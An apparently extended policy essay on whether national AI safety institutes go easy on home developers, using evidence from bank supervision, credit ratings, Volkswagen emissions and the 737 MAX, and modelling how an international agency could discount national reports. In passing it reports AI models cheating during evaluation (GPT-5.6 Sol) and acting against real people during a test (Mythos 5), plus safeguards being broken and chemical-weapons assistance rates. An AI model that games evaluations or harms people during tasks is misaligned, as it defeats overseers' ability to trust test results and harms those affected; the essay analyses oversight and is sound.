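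In the euro area, each country supervised its own banks until November 2014. A weakness in this arrangement had already appeared in 2011, when the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, told 61 large banks to raise their core capital from 5 to 9 percent of risk-weighted assets by the end of June 2012. National supervisors had to approve each bank's plan.

A bank can meet such a target by finding more money to absorb losses, or by changing how it counts the money it has. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2020) found that banks did a lot of the latter. Between 2010 and 2012, the average bank in the exercise increased the capital it reported to regulators by 16.2 percent, but its book equity by only 6.1 percent. More than half of the improvement came from smaller deductions for items such as goodwill, which absorb losses poorly. The price of insurance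 against default did not fall for these banks relative to others, so investors apparently did not think these banks had become safer.

There was more recounting in countries where credit was likely to become scarce and where supervisors had more discretion. Gropp and colleagues concluded that national authorities were helping their own banks pass a European test. They inferred this from the pattern across countries, because they could not observe the supervisors' decisions directly.

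Before the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the largest banks, it had outsiders review their books. At its height the review involved more than 6,000 experts, and it examined over 119,000 borrowers in detail. The ECB's *Aggregate Report on the Comprehensive Assessment* (2014) shows that the 130 banks reviewed had overstated the value of their assets by €47.5 billion and had €135.9 billion more in bad or doubtful loans than they had reported. Italian banks needed the largest correction to asset values, €12.0 billion, followed by Greek banks with €7.6 billion, German banks with €6.7 billion and French banks with €5.6 billion. After a stress test, 25 banks were short of capital by a total of €24.6 billion. Nine of the 25 were Italian, according to Mondaq's *ECB Comprehensive Assessment Results Announced*.

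These figures do not measure national favouritism. The correction to asset values was only about 0.2 percent of the banks' €22 trillion in assets, and the ECB acknowledged that many of the banks concerned had broken no accounting rule. About €55 billion of the extra bad loans came from applying one definition everywhere, and the other €81 billion or so came from reading the loan files. National authorities also did much of the review. The ECB had an interest in the result too, since a new supervisor benefits from uncovering old problems before it becomes responsible for them. Every national supervisor had examined mostly its own banks, so the review could not show whether any would have been stricter with foreign ones.

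The evidence from after the handover is more informative. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, studied German companies that had loans from several banks at once, where some of the banks moved to ECB supervision and others stayed with the national supervisor. A bank must estimate how risky each borrower is, and a lower estimate lets it hold less capital. Two banks that lend to the same company face the same chance that it will go bankrupt, so they should give similar estimates.

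Under national supervision, large banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than small banks did for loans to the same company, although the large banks' losses on such loans were 0.6 percentage points higher. After the ECB took over, the large banks' risk weights rose by about 7 percentage points relative to those of the other banks, and the difference largely disappeared. Banks also reported higher risks when fewer of the supervisors on their ECB team came from their own country.

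Haselmann and colleagues also found that national supervisors had favoured large banks, but saw no sign that they had gone easy on struggling ones, as they might to protect the economy. This differs somewhat from the American finding about unemployment, although American state supervisors were also more lenient with larger banks. Banking research therefore supports at least two explanations for leniency, concern for the local economy and closeness to powerful firms, and their importance may differ between countries.

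Under the ECB, however, the large banks' models became worse at telling borrowers apart among the less risky loans, and the spread of their estimates of the chance of default shrank by 6 percent. Haselmann and colleagues took this as a sign that the ECB treated banks more equally but knew less about them. Large banks also reduced lending, and risky assets moved to smaller banks that national authorities still supervised. A separate study of 746 banks, *Centralised or decentralised banking supervision?*, likewise found that banks under the ECB reduced their credit risk compared with banks under national supervisors.

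### Credit ratings of home countries

The bank studies cover public supervisors, who can change what a bank does. Credit rating agencies are private companies, but they are closer to AI institutes in one respect, because they only publish opinions. An agency grades governments on how likely they are to repay their debts, usually on a scale with AAA at the top.

Fuchs and Gehring, in *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings*, compared nine agencies from six countries, which rated up to 143 governments between 1990 and 2013. They converted the ratings to a 21-point scale and estimated the rating that each country's economy and politics would justify. On average, an agency rated its home country 0.95 points higher than it would have rated a foreign country with the same record. From September 2008, when the financial crisis became acute, the advantage grew to 1.7 points. One point is the difference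 between AA and AA+, for example, and can matter a great deal to a government near a threshold below which some investors are not allowed to buy its bonds.

The raw ratings can differ by much more. At one point the American agency Moody's rated the United States AAA, while the Chinese agency Dagong rated it A, five grades lower. Something besides the American economy presumably influenced at least one of these ratings, but the comparison alone does not show which one.

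Fuchs and Gehring found that agencies also gave higher ratings to countries whose languages resembled their own. When they controlled for this, the home country's advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Better information did not seem to explain the advantage, since having an office in the foreign country made no difference and home agencies were no quicker to notice changes. For the German agency Feri, the effect of language disappeared after controlling for how much Germans trusted people from each country. Fuchs and Gehring concluded that analysts see the same risks more optimistically in places they trust.

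Financial ties had a smaller effect. Agencies rated a country somewhat higher if banks from the agency's home country had lent heavily to it. Diplomatic and military ties had at best a weak effect.

If this is right, an analyst can favour the home country while sincerely believing the report, and a rule against political interference would not prevent this. The evidence that trust causes the bias is less secure than the evidence for the bias itself, because it comes from one agency and European countries. Only nine agencies could be compared with their home countries. The bias also did not stop every unwelcome rating. Standard & Poor's downgraded the United States in August 2011, and later claimed that a $5 billion government lawsuit against it was retaliation.

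### Volkswagen and the national approval of cars

To sell a model throughout the European Union, a car maker needed approval from only one national authority, which it could choose. The maker also paid the laboratory that ran the tests. All the other member states then had to accept the result. An international AI agency would have to consider much the same reliance on a foreign examiner.

The emissions test for diesel cars was a fixed laboratory routine of about 20 minutes. Volkswagen programmed engines to detect the test and clean their exhaust properly only while it ran. American regulators exposed this in September 2015, after researchers at West Virginia University had measured the cars' emissions on the road. The American case involved about 590,000 cars, according to European Sources Online. Millions more were on European roads, approved by European authorities that had not found the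 software.

The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry that December. Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) describes large discrepancies between emissions in the laboratory and on the road. According to AK Europa, which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, the committee found that the Commission and the member states had known of such discrepancies as early as 2005. EUbusiness reported that Gerben-Jan Gerbrandy, one of the two members in charge of the inquiry, blamed "undue delays in decision-making, negligence and maladministration".

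The committee concluded that member states had broken EU law by failing to act. According to a summary on Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work, national investigations suggested that most diesel cars used some strategy to defeat the test, yet no authority withdrew an approval, and any recalls or refits were voluntary. Not all German recalls were voluntary, however. In October 2015 the German authority, the KBA, rejected Volkswagen's offer of a voluntary recall and ordered a compulsory one for about 2.4 million cars. It was gentler with other diesel models, and in April 2016 German makers agreed to recall 630,000 cars voluntarily.

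The KBA belongs to the German transport ministry, but its failure to find the software is weaker evidence than it seems that it was protecting Volkswagen. Authorities in Britain, Luxembourg and Spain had also approved cars from the Volkswagen group without finding the software, and Britain and Luxembourg had much less to lose than Germany if Volkswagen suffered. This suggests that the whole system was poor at catching cheats, perhaps because authorities competed for the makers' business and nobody was looking for such software.

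That explanation excuses the authorities less than it seems to. They had known for ten years that cars polluted more on the road than in the test, and equipment for measuring road emissions existed. By continuing to use a test they knew was misleading, they chose not to find out how much cars really polluted, whatever their budgets.

A dispute about Fiat provides better evidence of home favouritism, because two national authorities disagreed about the same cars. In 2016 the KBA reported that the exhaust cleaning in some Fiat models switched off after about 22 minutes, just longer than the official test. The Italian government, which had approved the cars, insisted they were legal. The Commission tried to mediate and in 2017 opened proceedings against Italy. Neither side was neutral, since Germany had a reason to divert attention from Volkswagen, but each government was stricter with the other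 country's carmaker than with its own. American regulators fit this pattern less well, because in 1998 they had made domestic makers of truck engines pay heavily over similar software.

The European Parliament's *Recommendation following the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (April 2017) called for faster adoption of tests on the road. The larger reform was Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020. National authorities still approve cars for the whole Union, but each country must keep approval separate from checks on cars already on sale. It must check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 that its residents registered in the previous year. The Commission can test cars itself, order recalls across the Union and fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle.

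The regulation therefore does not rely entirely on the first authority. A carmaker with a friendly authority at home now has to expect that someone else may buy the same car and test it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The United States also lets aircraft makers do part of the certification work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to approve parts of their own company's designs. It supervises them and keeps the decisions it considers most important. Without this arrangement, the FAA would need far more engineers. European regulators also rely heavily on the makers' engineers.

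The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing first designed it for certain steep, fast turns and later extended it to low speeds, where it acted much more forcefully. In the summary of its later review, the FAA (2021) listed first that the software relied on a single sensor and second that it could activate repeatedly. Two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed a total of 346 people.

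The FAA then invited regulators from nine other jurisdictions, including China and the European Union, to join it and NASA in reviewing how it had certified the flight controls. This panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It had an independent chair, and none of its FAA members had worked on the original certification. The panel spent two weeks going through documents held by Boeing.

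The panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it, partly because of the FAA's "limited involvement", according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The agency sometimes failed to follow its own rules, used outdated procedures and lacked resources and expertise, according to Insurance Journal's *Global Safety Regulators Fault U.S., ‘Undue Pressure’ from Boeing for 737 Max* (2019). PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that Boeing had also withheld key information from regulators. Some of the design standards for the aircraft dated from 1967, when the first 737 was certified, because the rules allow a maker to treat a new version as a change to an old design.

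There was also improper influence, much of it inside the company. The panel found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who exercised the FAA's authority. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* described the company as effectively auditing its own design. Even an FAA engineer who wanted to be strict could have approved the aircraft, because the people who understood the change worked for Boeing.

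The review cannot show that the FAA treated Boeing better than it would have treated Airbus, because the panel examined a single aircraft and did not compare it with a foreign one. The panel also pointed out that the United States had had only one airline passenger death in more than ten years, which would be unlikely if the FAA had routinely ignored danger.

The days after the second crash allow a rough comparison between countries. The FAA, the regulator with the largest home stake, was the last major regulator to ground the aircraft. China and Indonesia grounded it on 11 March 2019, one day after the crash. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed on 12 March. Meanwhile, the FAA had told other countries that it still considered the aircraft safe to fly. Canada grounded it on 13 March, and the FAA did so a few hours later.

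The FAA said it had delayed because it was waiting for data connecting the two crashes, and Canada, which does not make the 737, waited almost as long for the same reason. China may have had other motives, since it was developing a competing airliner and was in a trade dispute with the United States. But two new aircraft of the same type had crashed within five months, and the regulators that acted without waiting for proof turned out to be right.

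Before the crashes, EASA had accepted much of the FAA's work under an agreement between the European Union and the United States. Afterwards it insisted on doing its own examination of the changes to the 737 MAX, widened its review beyond MCAS and carried out its own test flights. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020 and EASA ten weeks later. EASA let pilots disconnect a false stall warning, which the FAA had not done, and temporarily banned autopilot for some precise landings. It also promised to be more involved in certifying later Boeing aircraft. EASA repeated the parts of the American work where a mistake could cause a crash but still used other American findings, which would have been very expensive to do without.

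### How far these results apply to AI

Home examiners are most lenient where they have discretion and where the outcome matters to the home economy. This finding carries over best to AI testing, because testers have plenty of discretion and the American economy depends heavily on AI investment. State bank supervisors became more lenient when unemployment rose, so an AI institute's clean reports deserve more suspicion during a slump in its country's AI industry than during a boom.

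State bank supervisors in the United States were lenient even though CAMELS ratings are confidential, so secrecy alone does not make an examiner candid. This weakens the argument that a government will at least want accurate reports from its AI institute for its own private use. The comparison is imperfect because even a confidential rating can cost a bank money, whereas a private test of an AI model may have no such effect.

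The credit rating study gives another reason, besides their governments' alliance, to be careful when UK AISI and the US center agree. British and American testers share a language, and some have worked at the same companies, so they probably trust each other's explanations more readily than a Chinese developer's. UK AISI's record of publishing American firms' faults is evidence against a strong bias of this kind.

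A larger budget would help show whether the US center reports fewer weaknesses than UK AISI because it lacks capacity or because it favours American firms. If its budget doubled and it still found fewer weaknesses in American closed models than in Chinese open ones, a lack of resources would be a less convincing explanation. But the banking study found that examiners' training and experience mattered and their number did not, so the center might spend the extra money on junior staff and improve very little.

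The 737 MAX also shows how a regulator can lose track of a product that changes after the first assessment. AI developers often change their models and safeguards, as OpenAI did after UK AISI broke the safeguards on GPT-5.5. An institute that can no longer check the new version without the developer's engineers is in the position the FAA was in with MCAS.

These numbers cannot be applied to AI institutes. The rough figure of 39 percent for American state supervisors comes from banks rated 1 or 2 under common rules, and nobody knows whether AI institutes are better or worse. There are also too few AI models to repeat the study. Suppose an independent laboratory found serious weaknesses in ten home models and ten foreign ones, and an institute reported six of the first ten and nine of the second. An institute that treated both groups alike would still produce a difference at least that large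 in the same direction about 15 percent of the time.

AI testing also lacks settled standards. European law set a limit for nitrogen oxides in milligrams per kilometre, so anyone with the right equipment could show that a car exceeded it. No law defines how many steps of a simulated attack a model must complete to count as dangerous. Without such a threshold, an institute can defend almost any lenient conclusion, and foreign critics can accuse it of leniency almost regardless of what it concludes.

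Failures are also harder to see in AI testing. Researchers could tell that lenient bank supervisors had probably been wrong because the banks later got into trouble. If a lenient test misses an AI model's ability to help build a weapon, there may be no sign of the mistake for years, and after an attack investigators may be unable to tell which model the attackers used. Weak safeguards are easier to check. When an institute calls a model's safeguards strong, outsiders can record how long they take to break after release. If safeguards rated strong regularly failed sooner on home models than on foreign ones, that would be evidence of favouritism, and outsiders could collect it without seeing secret test results.

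When EASA lost confidence in the FAA, it had its own engineers and test pilots, access to the aircraft and the legal power to ban it from European airspace. An international AI agency would probably start with none of these. It could repeat tests on open-weight models and on closed models already on sale, as the European Commission can now do with cars, but probably not on unreleased models.

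## How an international agency could discount a national report

An international AI agency that couldn't test an unreleased model itself would have to decide how much weight to give a national institute's report. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 percent of new models have a serious flaw, and that the institute's test catches 80 percent of the flawed models but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones. Nobody has measured these figures for AI testing.

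### What a clean report is worth

Of 1,000 home models, 300 are then flawed and 700 are sound. The test flags 240 of the flawed models and 70 of the sound ones, so an honest institute publishes 310 adverse findings and 690 clean reports. Sixty of the clean reports are about flawed models, so a clean report lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 30 percent to about 9 percent.

A lenient institute runs the same test but reports some of its adverse findings as clean. If its leniency rate is one half, it adds 155 models to the clean list, 120 of them flawed. The list then has 845 models, 180 of them flawed, so a clean report lowers the chance that a model is flawed only to about 21 percent.

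An agency need not discount a national institute's adverse findings about home firms, because leniency makes them rarer but no less reliable. The lenient institute publishes 155 adverse findings, of which 120 (77 percent) are about flawed models. The honest institute publishes 310, of which 240 (also 77 percent) are about flawed models.

| Leniency rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean report | Chance of a flaw after an adverse finding |
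|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 77% |
| 10% | 12% | 77% |
| 25% | 16% | 77% |
| 50% | 21% | 77% |
| 75% | 26% | 77% |
| 100% | 30% | The institute publishes none |

In general, if L is the leniency rate, s the share of flaws that the test catches and f the share of sound models that it wrongly flags, then

odds of a flaw after a clean report = original odds × (1 − s(1 − L)) / (1 − f(1 − L)).

The fraction is 0.22 for the honest institute and 0.63 for the lenient one. An agency would need a little more than three independent clean reports from institutes that lenient to be as reassured as by one from the honest institute. Three reports from the same lenient institute wouldn't count as independent, because the same pressure could have affected all of them.

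The figure stays at 77 percent only if the institute withholds real flaws and false alarms at the same rate. If officials demanded extra proof before publishing anything bad about a home firm, they might withhold half of the real flaws and nine-tenths of the false alarms, and a published finding would be right 94 percent of the time. If they withheld half of the real flaws but published every false alarm, it would be right only 63 percent of the time. Officials seem more likely to demand extra proof when the news is embarrassing.

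To interpret a single report, the agency needs only an average estimate of the leniency rate, which helps when the evidence is thin. If it thinks the rate is equally likely to be zero or one half, a clean report leaves a 16 percent chance of a flaw, the same as if the rate were known to be one quarter. The discount matters only if it changes a decision. An agency that orders a second test whenever the chance of a flaw exceeds 15 percent would accept a clean report from an honest institute but order a second test after one from a lenient institute. An agency with a limit of 25 percent would accept both reports.

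### Reports on rivals

When assessing a rival's model, a biased institute may instead report some of its clean results as adverse, for example by counting a trivial weakness as a serious one. Suppose it does this with half of them. Of 1,000 rival models, it would then report 655 as flawed, of which only 270 are. An adverse finding would raise the probability of a flaw from 30 percent to 41 percent, compared with 77 percent if the institute were unbiased. A clean report would still lower it to 9 percent, because the institute has no motive to invent good news about a rival.

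If the institute exaggerates by turning just a tenth of its clean results about rivals into adverse ones, the 77 percent falls to 65 percent. Clean results are more common than adverse ones, so changing even a small share of them adds many false warnings. But exaggeration is easier to expose than silence, at least when the rival's model is open-weight and anyone can repeat the test. The US center's reports on Chinese models have held up fairly well under such checks, so a heavy discount on them would be hard to justify.

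A government can also turn against one of its own country's firms, as the American government did over Anthropic's Fable. The agency should therefore record both where the firm has its headquarters and what the government wanted at the time of each test.

### Why an interested expert can give only coarse advice

An institute could score a model's safety on a fine scale rather than report only "clean" or "adverse". Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much of such a score a reader can believe when the expert has an interest in the outcome and nobody can check the advice. Economists call such advice cheap talk because the expert faces no direct penalty for a false statement.

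In the simplest version of the model, a national institute knows how safe an AI system is on a scale from 0 to 1. The agency knows only that every value on the scale is equally likely. It wants its level of trust to equal the true safety, and its loss grows with the square of the error. The institute wants the agency's trust to exceed the true safety by an amount b, the bias.

An institute with even a small bias cannot credibly report exact scores. If the agency believed the scores and the bias b were 0.05, an institute with a model at 0.60 would report 0.65. The agency would learn to subtract 0.05, the institute would add more, and eventually the agency could learn nothing from the reported scores.

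A biased institute can still report credibly if it uses broad grades. Suppose it wants the agency to choose a value 0.05 above the model's true position on a scale from 0 to 1. It can then credibly use three grades, covering 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47 and 0.47 to 1. The agency responds to each grade by choosing the middle of its range, which is about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. An institute whose model is at 0.40 would like the agency to choose 0.45. The middle grade leads to 0.30, which is 0.15 too low, while the top grade leads to 0.73, which is 0.28 too high. The institute therefore truthfully reports the middle grade, because exaggerating would move the agency's choice further from the one it wants.

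| Bias b | Most grades a reader can believe | Boundaries between grades |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | Six boundaries, closest together at the unsafe end |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None, so the grade is worthless |

The rule behind the table is that N grades are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. Each grade is wider than the one below it by 4b, so the safest grade is always the vaguest. With a bias of 0.20, "safe" covers nine-tenths of the scale, while "unsafe" is reserved for the very worst models and is therefore very informative. This agrees with the arithmetic above, in which only good news about a home firm loses value.

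The numbers apply only to this simple case, but Sobel and Crawford proved under much broader assumptions that the expert can reveal only which range the truth falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and fixed mistakes in the proof, and the theorem still stands. The expert can convey information only if the two sides share some interest. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2024), an adviser who wants the same decision whatever the facts can convey nothing. Governments probably aren't that extreme, since they suffer too if a home firm's model goes badly wrong.

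### Evidence that others can check

The limit on grades applies only to statements that nobody can check and that carry no direct penalty for the speaker. Anthropic relayed the US center's praise for Fable's safeguards to the public without any data, so the praise was close to this kind of statement. If the center had published the attacks it tried, the number of attempts and the transcripts, another laboratory could have repeated some of the work, and the center would have risked its reputation by slanting the result.

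In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) studied experts who can mislead their readers but are deterred from it, which can be by random audits, the work of falsifying data or a dislike of lying. As these deterrents grow stronger, reports come close to the truth. When they are moderate, nearly every expert exaggerates somewhat, and many of the best cases get the same top grade. Readers expect this and discount all the reports, so they aren't fooled on average. Kartik's example is a stockbroker's analyst who recommends shares that their own firm is helping to sell.

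An agency could make misleading reports riskier for an institute without checking every one. It could pick one report in ten at random and repeat the tests once the model is on sale. An institute wouldn't know beforehand which report the agency would choose. But published data about one test can't reveal other tests the institute didn't disclose, so the agency would also need a list of everything the institute had tested.

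Asking more institutes for reports may or may not help. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) found that when hiding or falsifying information is costly, one expert's openness encourages another's. When publishing checkable information is costly, each expert may leave the work to the others, and the reader can be worse off with more experts. An agency that wanted several national reports on each model might therefore have to help pay for writing them up.

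### Estimating the leniency rate

The agency can't see adverse findings that an institute has hidden, so it needs another tester's results on the same models. Suppose it learned of ten adverse findings about home firms, five of which the institute had reported as clean. The estimated leniency rate would be 50 percent, but the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 81 percent. In the example with a 30 percent prior, the chance of a flaw after a clean report could then be anywhere from 14 to 27 percent. Even if the institute had hidden none of the ten, its leniency rate could be as high as 31 percent.

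With 20 buried findings out of 40, the interval would still run from about 34 to 66 percent. Early discounts would rest mostly on judgment, and an agency that published them to a decimal place would overstate their precision.

Real comparisons are even less certain, because an honest institute will sometimes miss what another laboratory found. If an equally accurate and honest institute retested the 310 models that the test flagged in the first example, it would flag 80 percent of the 240 flawed ones and 10 percent of the 70 sound ones, or 199 in all. It would fail to confirm 36 percent of the laboratory's adverse findings, even without any leniency.

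An agency can estimate an institute's leniency toward home models by using its assessments of foreign models as a baseline. If the institute confirms 64 percent of a laboratory's adverse findings about foreign models but only 32 percent of those about home models, its leniency rate is about 1 − 32/64, or one half. This assumes that the two sets of models were equally hard to test and that the institute doesn't exaggerate flaws in foreign ones. Models from countries that aren't rivals would make the best baseline, but few frontier models come from such countries.

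The agency would need about 37 flagged home models and 37 flagged foreign ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. At the rate in the example, the laboratory would have to test about 120 of each, far more than any institute has published reports on.

### The joint tests and the independent testers

The American and British institutes have published three joint assessments, which are the closest thing available to calibration data. In the two assessments of American models, each institute ran its own tests and reported the results separately. The table shows the new model's score and, after the slash, the best score of any older model used for comparison.

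| Model and subject | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hacking | 32.5% / 35% | 36% / 29% |
| o1, hacking | 45% / 35% | 36% / 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, software and AI development | 57% / 48% | 66% / 64% |
| o1, software and AI development | 48% / 49% | 50% / 67% |

The institutes disagreed about whether each model was better at hacking than its predecessors, and in opposite directions. Favouritism towards American firms can't explain this, because the comparison models were American too. Claude trailed by one challenge on the American institute's set of 40, all of them public. The British institute used 47 challenges, including 32 it had built privately, and the table gives scores only for the "apprentice" level challenges. Both institutes disclosed that the version of o1 they received had trouble using software tools, and that they adapted their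 set-ups to help it recover from errors.

The only clear pair of adverse findings concerns Claude's safeguards, which both institutes found weak. The American institute did not suppress this one adverse finding about an American firm, but a single case is compatible with almost any rate of leniency. The case is also a poor test of independence, because the institutes published together and the American one could hardly have called the safeguards strong in the same document. When NIST announced the testing agreements in 2024, it had already said that the American institute would work closely with the British one on its advice to the two companies.

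The third joint assessment, of the Chinese model Kimi K3, can't be used this way. UK AISI and CAISI pooled their results, so readers can't see whether either institute was harsher. The institutes could have published their separate scores side by side with little extra effort.

Honest testers can get different scores for the same model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how American, British and Singaporean testers ran Meta's Llama 3.1 on the same school mathematics problems. The model scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test, 94.8 in Britain's and 96.4 in the United States'. The three teams then compared code and transcripts and found differences in how they extracted the answers and how long they let the model reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

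The gap was wider on a reading test, where the American institute gave the model 82.7, Singapore's gave it 77.5 and Britain's gave it 73.3. Unlike the other two, the American institute had told the model to reason step by step for this test and had spent longer improving the instructions. So although it gave an American model the highest mark on both tests, a gap of five or ten points between institutes is weak evidence of leniency until somebody has looked at the code.

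Independent testers could supply more pairs of reports on the same model. METR, an American nonprofit, and UK AISI both examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that cheating by the model badly compromised METR's investigation, which supports UK AISI's finding that the model cheats. But the agency can't use this pair to calibrate the US center's reports, because the center has published none on that model.

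The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the American security company Gray Swan, offers more material, with reports on 78 models. The company promises to publish every result, which would prevent selective publication if it keeps the promise. Its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models. For example, it estimates that an attacker has a 5.7 percent chance of getting help with chemical weapons in one attempt from Google's Gemini 4 Neon, compared with 1.4 percent from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

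To use these figures, an agency would first have to decide what counts as an adverse result. With a limit of 5 percent, Gemini's result would count as adverse but Astra's wouldn't, while with a limit of 1 percent both would. The agency would have to set the limit before seeing a national institute's results. Outsiders can't check Gray Swan's private test questions, and the company has interests of its own because AI developers have hired it for testing.

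Developers also influence which pairs exist. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few weeks earlier, the institute had disclosed that Mythos 5 had acted against real people and organisations during a test. Anthropic might have withheld Mythos 5.1 because only American companies were allowed to use it, but UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 under a similar restriction. If developers withhold the models most likely to embarrass them, the remaining pairs will make every institute look more candid than it is.

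### Choosing a rule

The simplest rule would apply the same discount to every clean report about a home firm. It needs no data and singles out no country, but the discount would be wrong for nearly every institute. Suppose one institute is honest, another has a leniency rate of 50 percent, and the agency assumes 25 percent for both. It would put the chance of a flaw after a clean report at 16 percent, when the correct figure is 9 percent for the honest institute and 21 percent for the lenient one. If the agency ordered a second test whenever the chance exceeded 12 percent, it would retest the honest institute's models unnecessarily, while a limit of 18 percent would lead it to accept the lenient institute's models without a second test.

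The agency could instead set the discount by institutional features, such as whether a minister can dismiss the institute's head at will, whether the institute publishes its test plan in advance and whether a company can veto publication. The NSA director's double role in classified testing, which the Federation of American Scientists criticises, would count against the American process. The agency could apply this rule from the first day, but formal features may not matter in practice. Researchers could infer little about central banks in developing countries from their legal independence, and a government could guarantee its AI institute's independence by statute and still pressure the director privately.

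A discount based on each institute's record would be fairer but slow to develop, though the agency could combine it with one based on the institute's features. The agency might begin by treating an institute with weak protections as though it had buried three of its last ten adverse findings. If five of the next ten known cases turned out to have been buried, the estimate would become eight out of 20, or 40 percent. In the running example, the chance of a flaw after a clean report would rise only from 17 to 19 percent. Ten more cases might take years to collect, so the starting judgment would matter for a long time.

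Under the strictest rule, the agency would reject any result that came without raw data. This would give institutes the strongest reason to be open. The network of national institutes has already taken a small step in that direction by agreeing on principles of reproducibility and transparency, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). But tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or attacks on real software produce data that nobody should publish, so the rule would exclude much of what governments know.

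A narrower version seems best. The agency would accept a result at full weight when it went against the government's interest, usually an adverse finding about a home firm or a clean report on a rival. It would ask for data, under secrecy if necessary, only when the result suited the government. If the institute refused, the agency would discount the result, basing the initial discount on the institute's features and adjusting it according to the institute's record. This approach would keep requests for secret material to a minimum and concentrate checking on the reports most likely to be wrong.

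### Nuclear declarations and aviation audits

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has relied for decades on information from governments that have a stake in its findings. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement declares all its nuclear material and runs its own accounting system. The IAEA sends inspectors to verify the declaration rather than marking it down by a percentage. They weigh and sample material, check seals and install cameras.

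The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement contains something like a discount for national reports. In deciding how much to inspect, the IAEA considers how effective the national accounting system is, whether the operators of nuclear plants are independent of it, and how well the state's reports have matched the inspectors' own measurements. Poor results on these lead to more inspection. Similarly, an international AI agency with a few testers of its own would do better to use an estimate of a national institute's leniency to decide how much to test than to adjust probabilities.

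The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what countries declare about their nuclear material, and this approach has caught false declarations. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the IAEA's chemical analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times. But before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq checked the declared material and missed a secret weapons programme, some of it at sites they were visiting. The IAEA then developed an Additional Protocol, which gives it more information and wider access.

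The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now words its conclusions according to what it could check. For a state without the Additional Protocol, it concludes only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For a state with the protocol, it can conclude that all nuclear material did. An AI agency could do the same by distinguishing "we found no problem in the results this institute gave us" from "we found no problem in the model". However, it would lack the physical checks available to nuclear inspectors. Plutonium leaves traces and its quantities have to add up, whereas an institute can delete an embarrassing test without creating a discrepancy in any accounts.

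The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, comes closer to grading the national authority itself. It audits how well each state supervises its airlines, airports and aircraft, publishes a percentage score for each state, and announces serious concerns separately. The score mainly reflects whether a state has the laws, staff and procedures it should have, so an authority could score well and still approve a dangerous design, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

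The FAA runs its own programme, with only two grades, for countries whose airlines fly to the United States. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing American routes but can't add new ones. India was in Category 2 from January 2014 to April 2015, and Mexico from May 2021 to September 2023. Both governments hired or trained inspectors and changed procedures to get out of Category 2. The grade worked because it cost their airlines money. But the FAA has a conflict of interest too, since American carriers could add flights to Mexico while Mexican airlines couldn't add flights to the United States.

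### Objections to a discount

States, especially powerful ones, would resent a published grade. When the IAEA began to tailor inspections more closely to each state, Russia complained that the method could become subjective and political. ICAO's experience suggests that governments will accept public scores if the questions are the same for everyone, but governments need ICAO's approval more than the United States or China needs that of a new AI agency. A government could stop sending reports after a bad grade. The agency could reduce the offence by publishing its criteria and keeping the leniency estimates confidential, although readers in small countries would then have to trust the agency as they now trust the institutes.

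Institutes could also adapt. If they knew that the agency marked down every favourable adjective, they could use stronger ones, which is the inflation in Kartik's model. If the discount depended on the share of findings an institute had buried, one that buried five of ten serious findings could publish 30 trivial ones about the same firms and lower its apparent rate from 50 percent to 12.5 percent. To prevent this, the agency would have to count only findings above a fixed level of severity, and set that level without help from the institute concerned.

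The objection that a uniform discount discourages candour is harder to answer. An honest institute's clean report should lower the chance of a flaw to 9 percent, but a reader who applies the standard discount will lower it only to 16 or 21 percent, so the home firm gets little benefit from the institute's careful work. In Kartik's model, an expert who reports the truth while everyone else exaggerates looks worse than they deserve. If every institute's reports get the same discount, an institute gains nothing by being honest, and its government may reasonably ask why it should accept adverse findings at all.

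Discounting does less harm if the agency gives more weight to an institute's later favorable reports once it has published adverse findings about home firms. An institute can also avoid most of the discount immediately by sharing its data. Neither reward gives much incentive to a director who expects to be gone within a year, so a government that wanted its institute's reports to carry more weight would have to protect the people who publish adverse findings or share data.

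### Who could apply such rules

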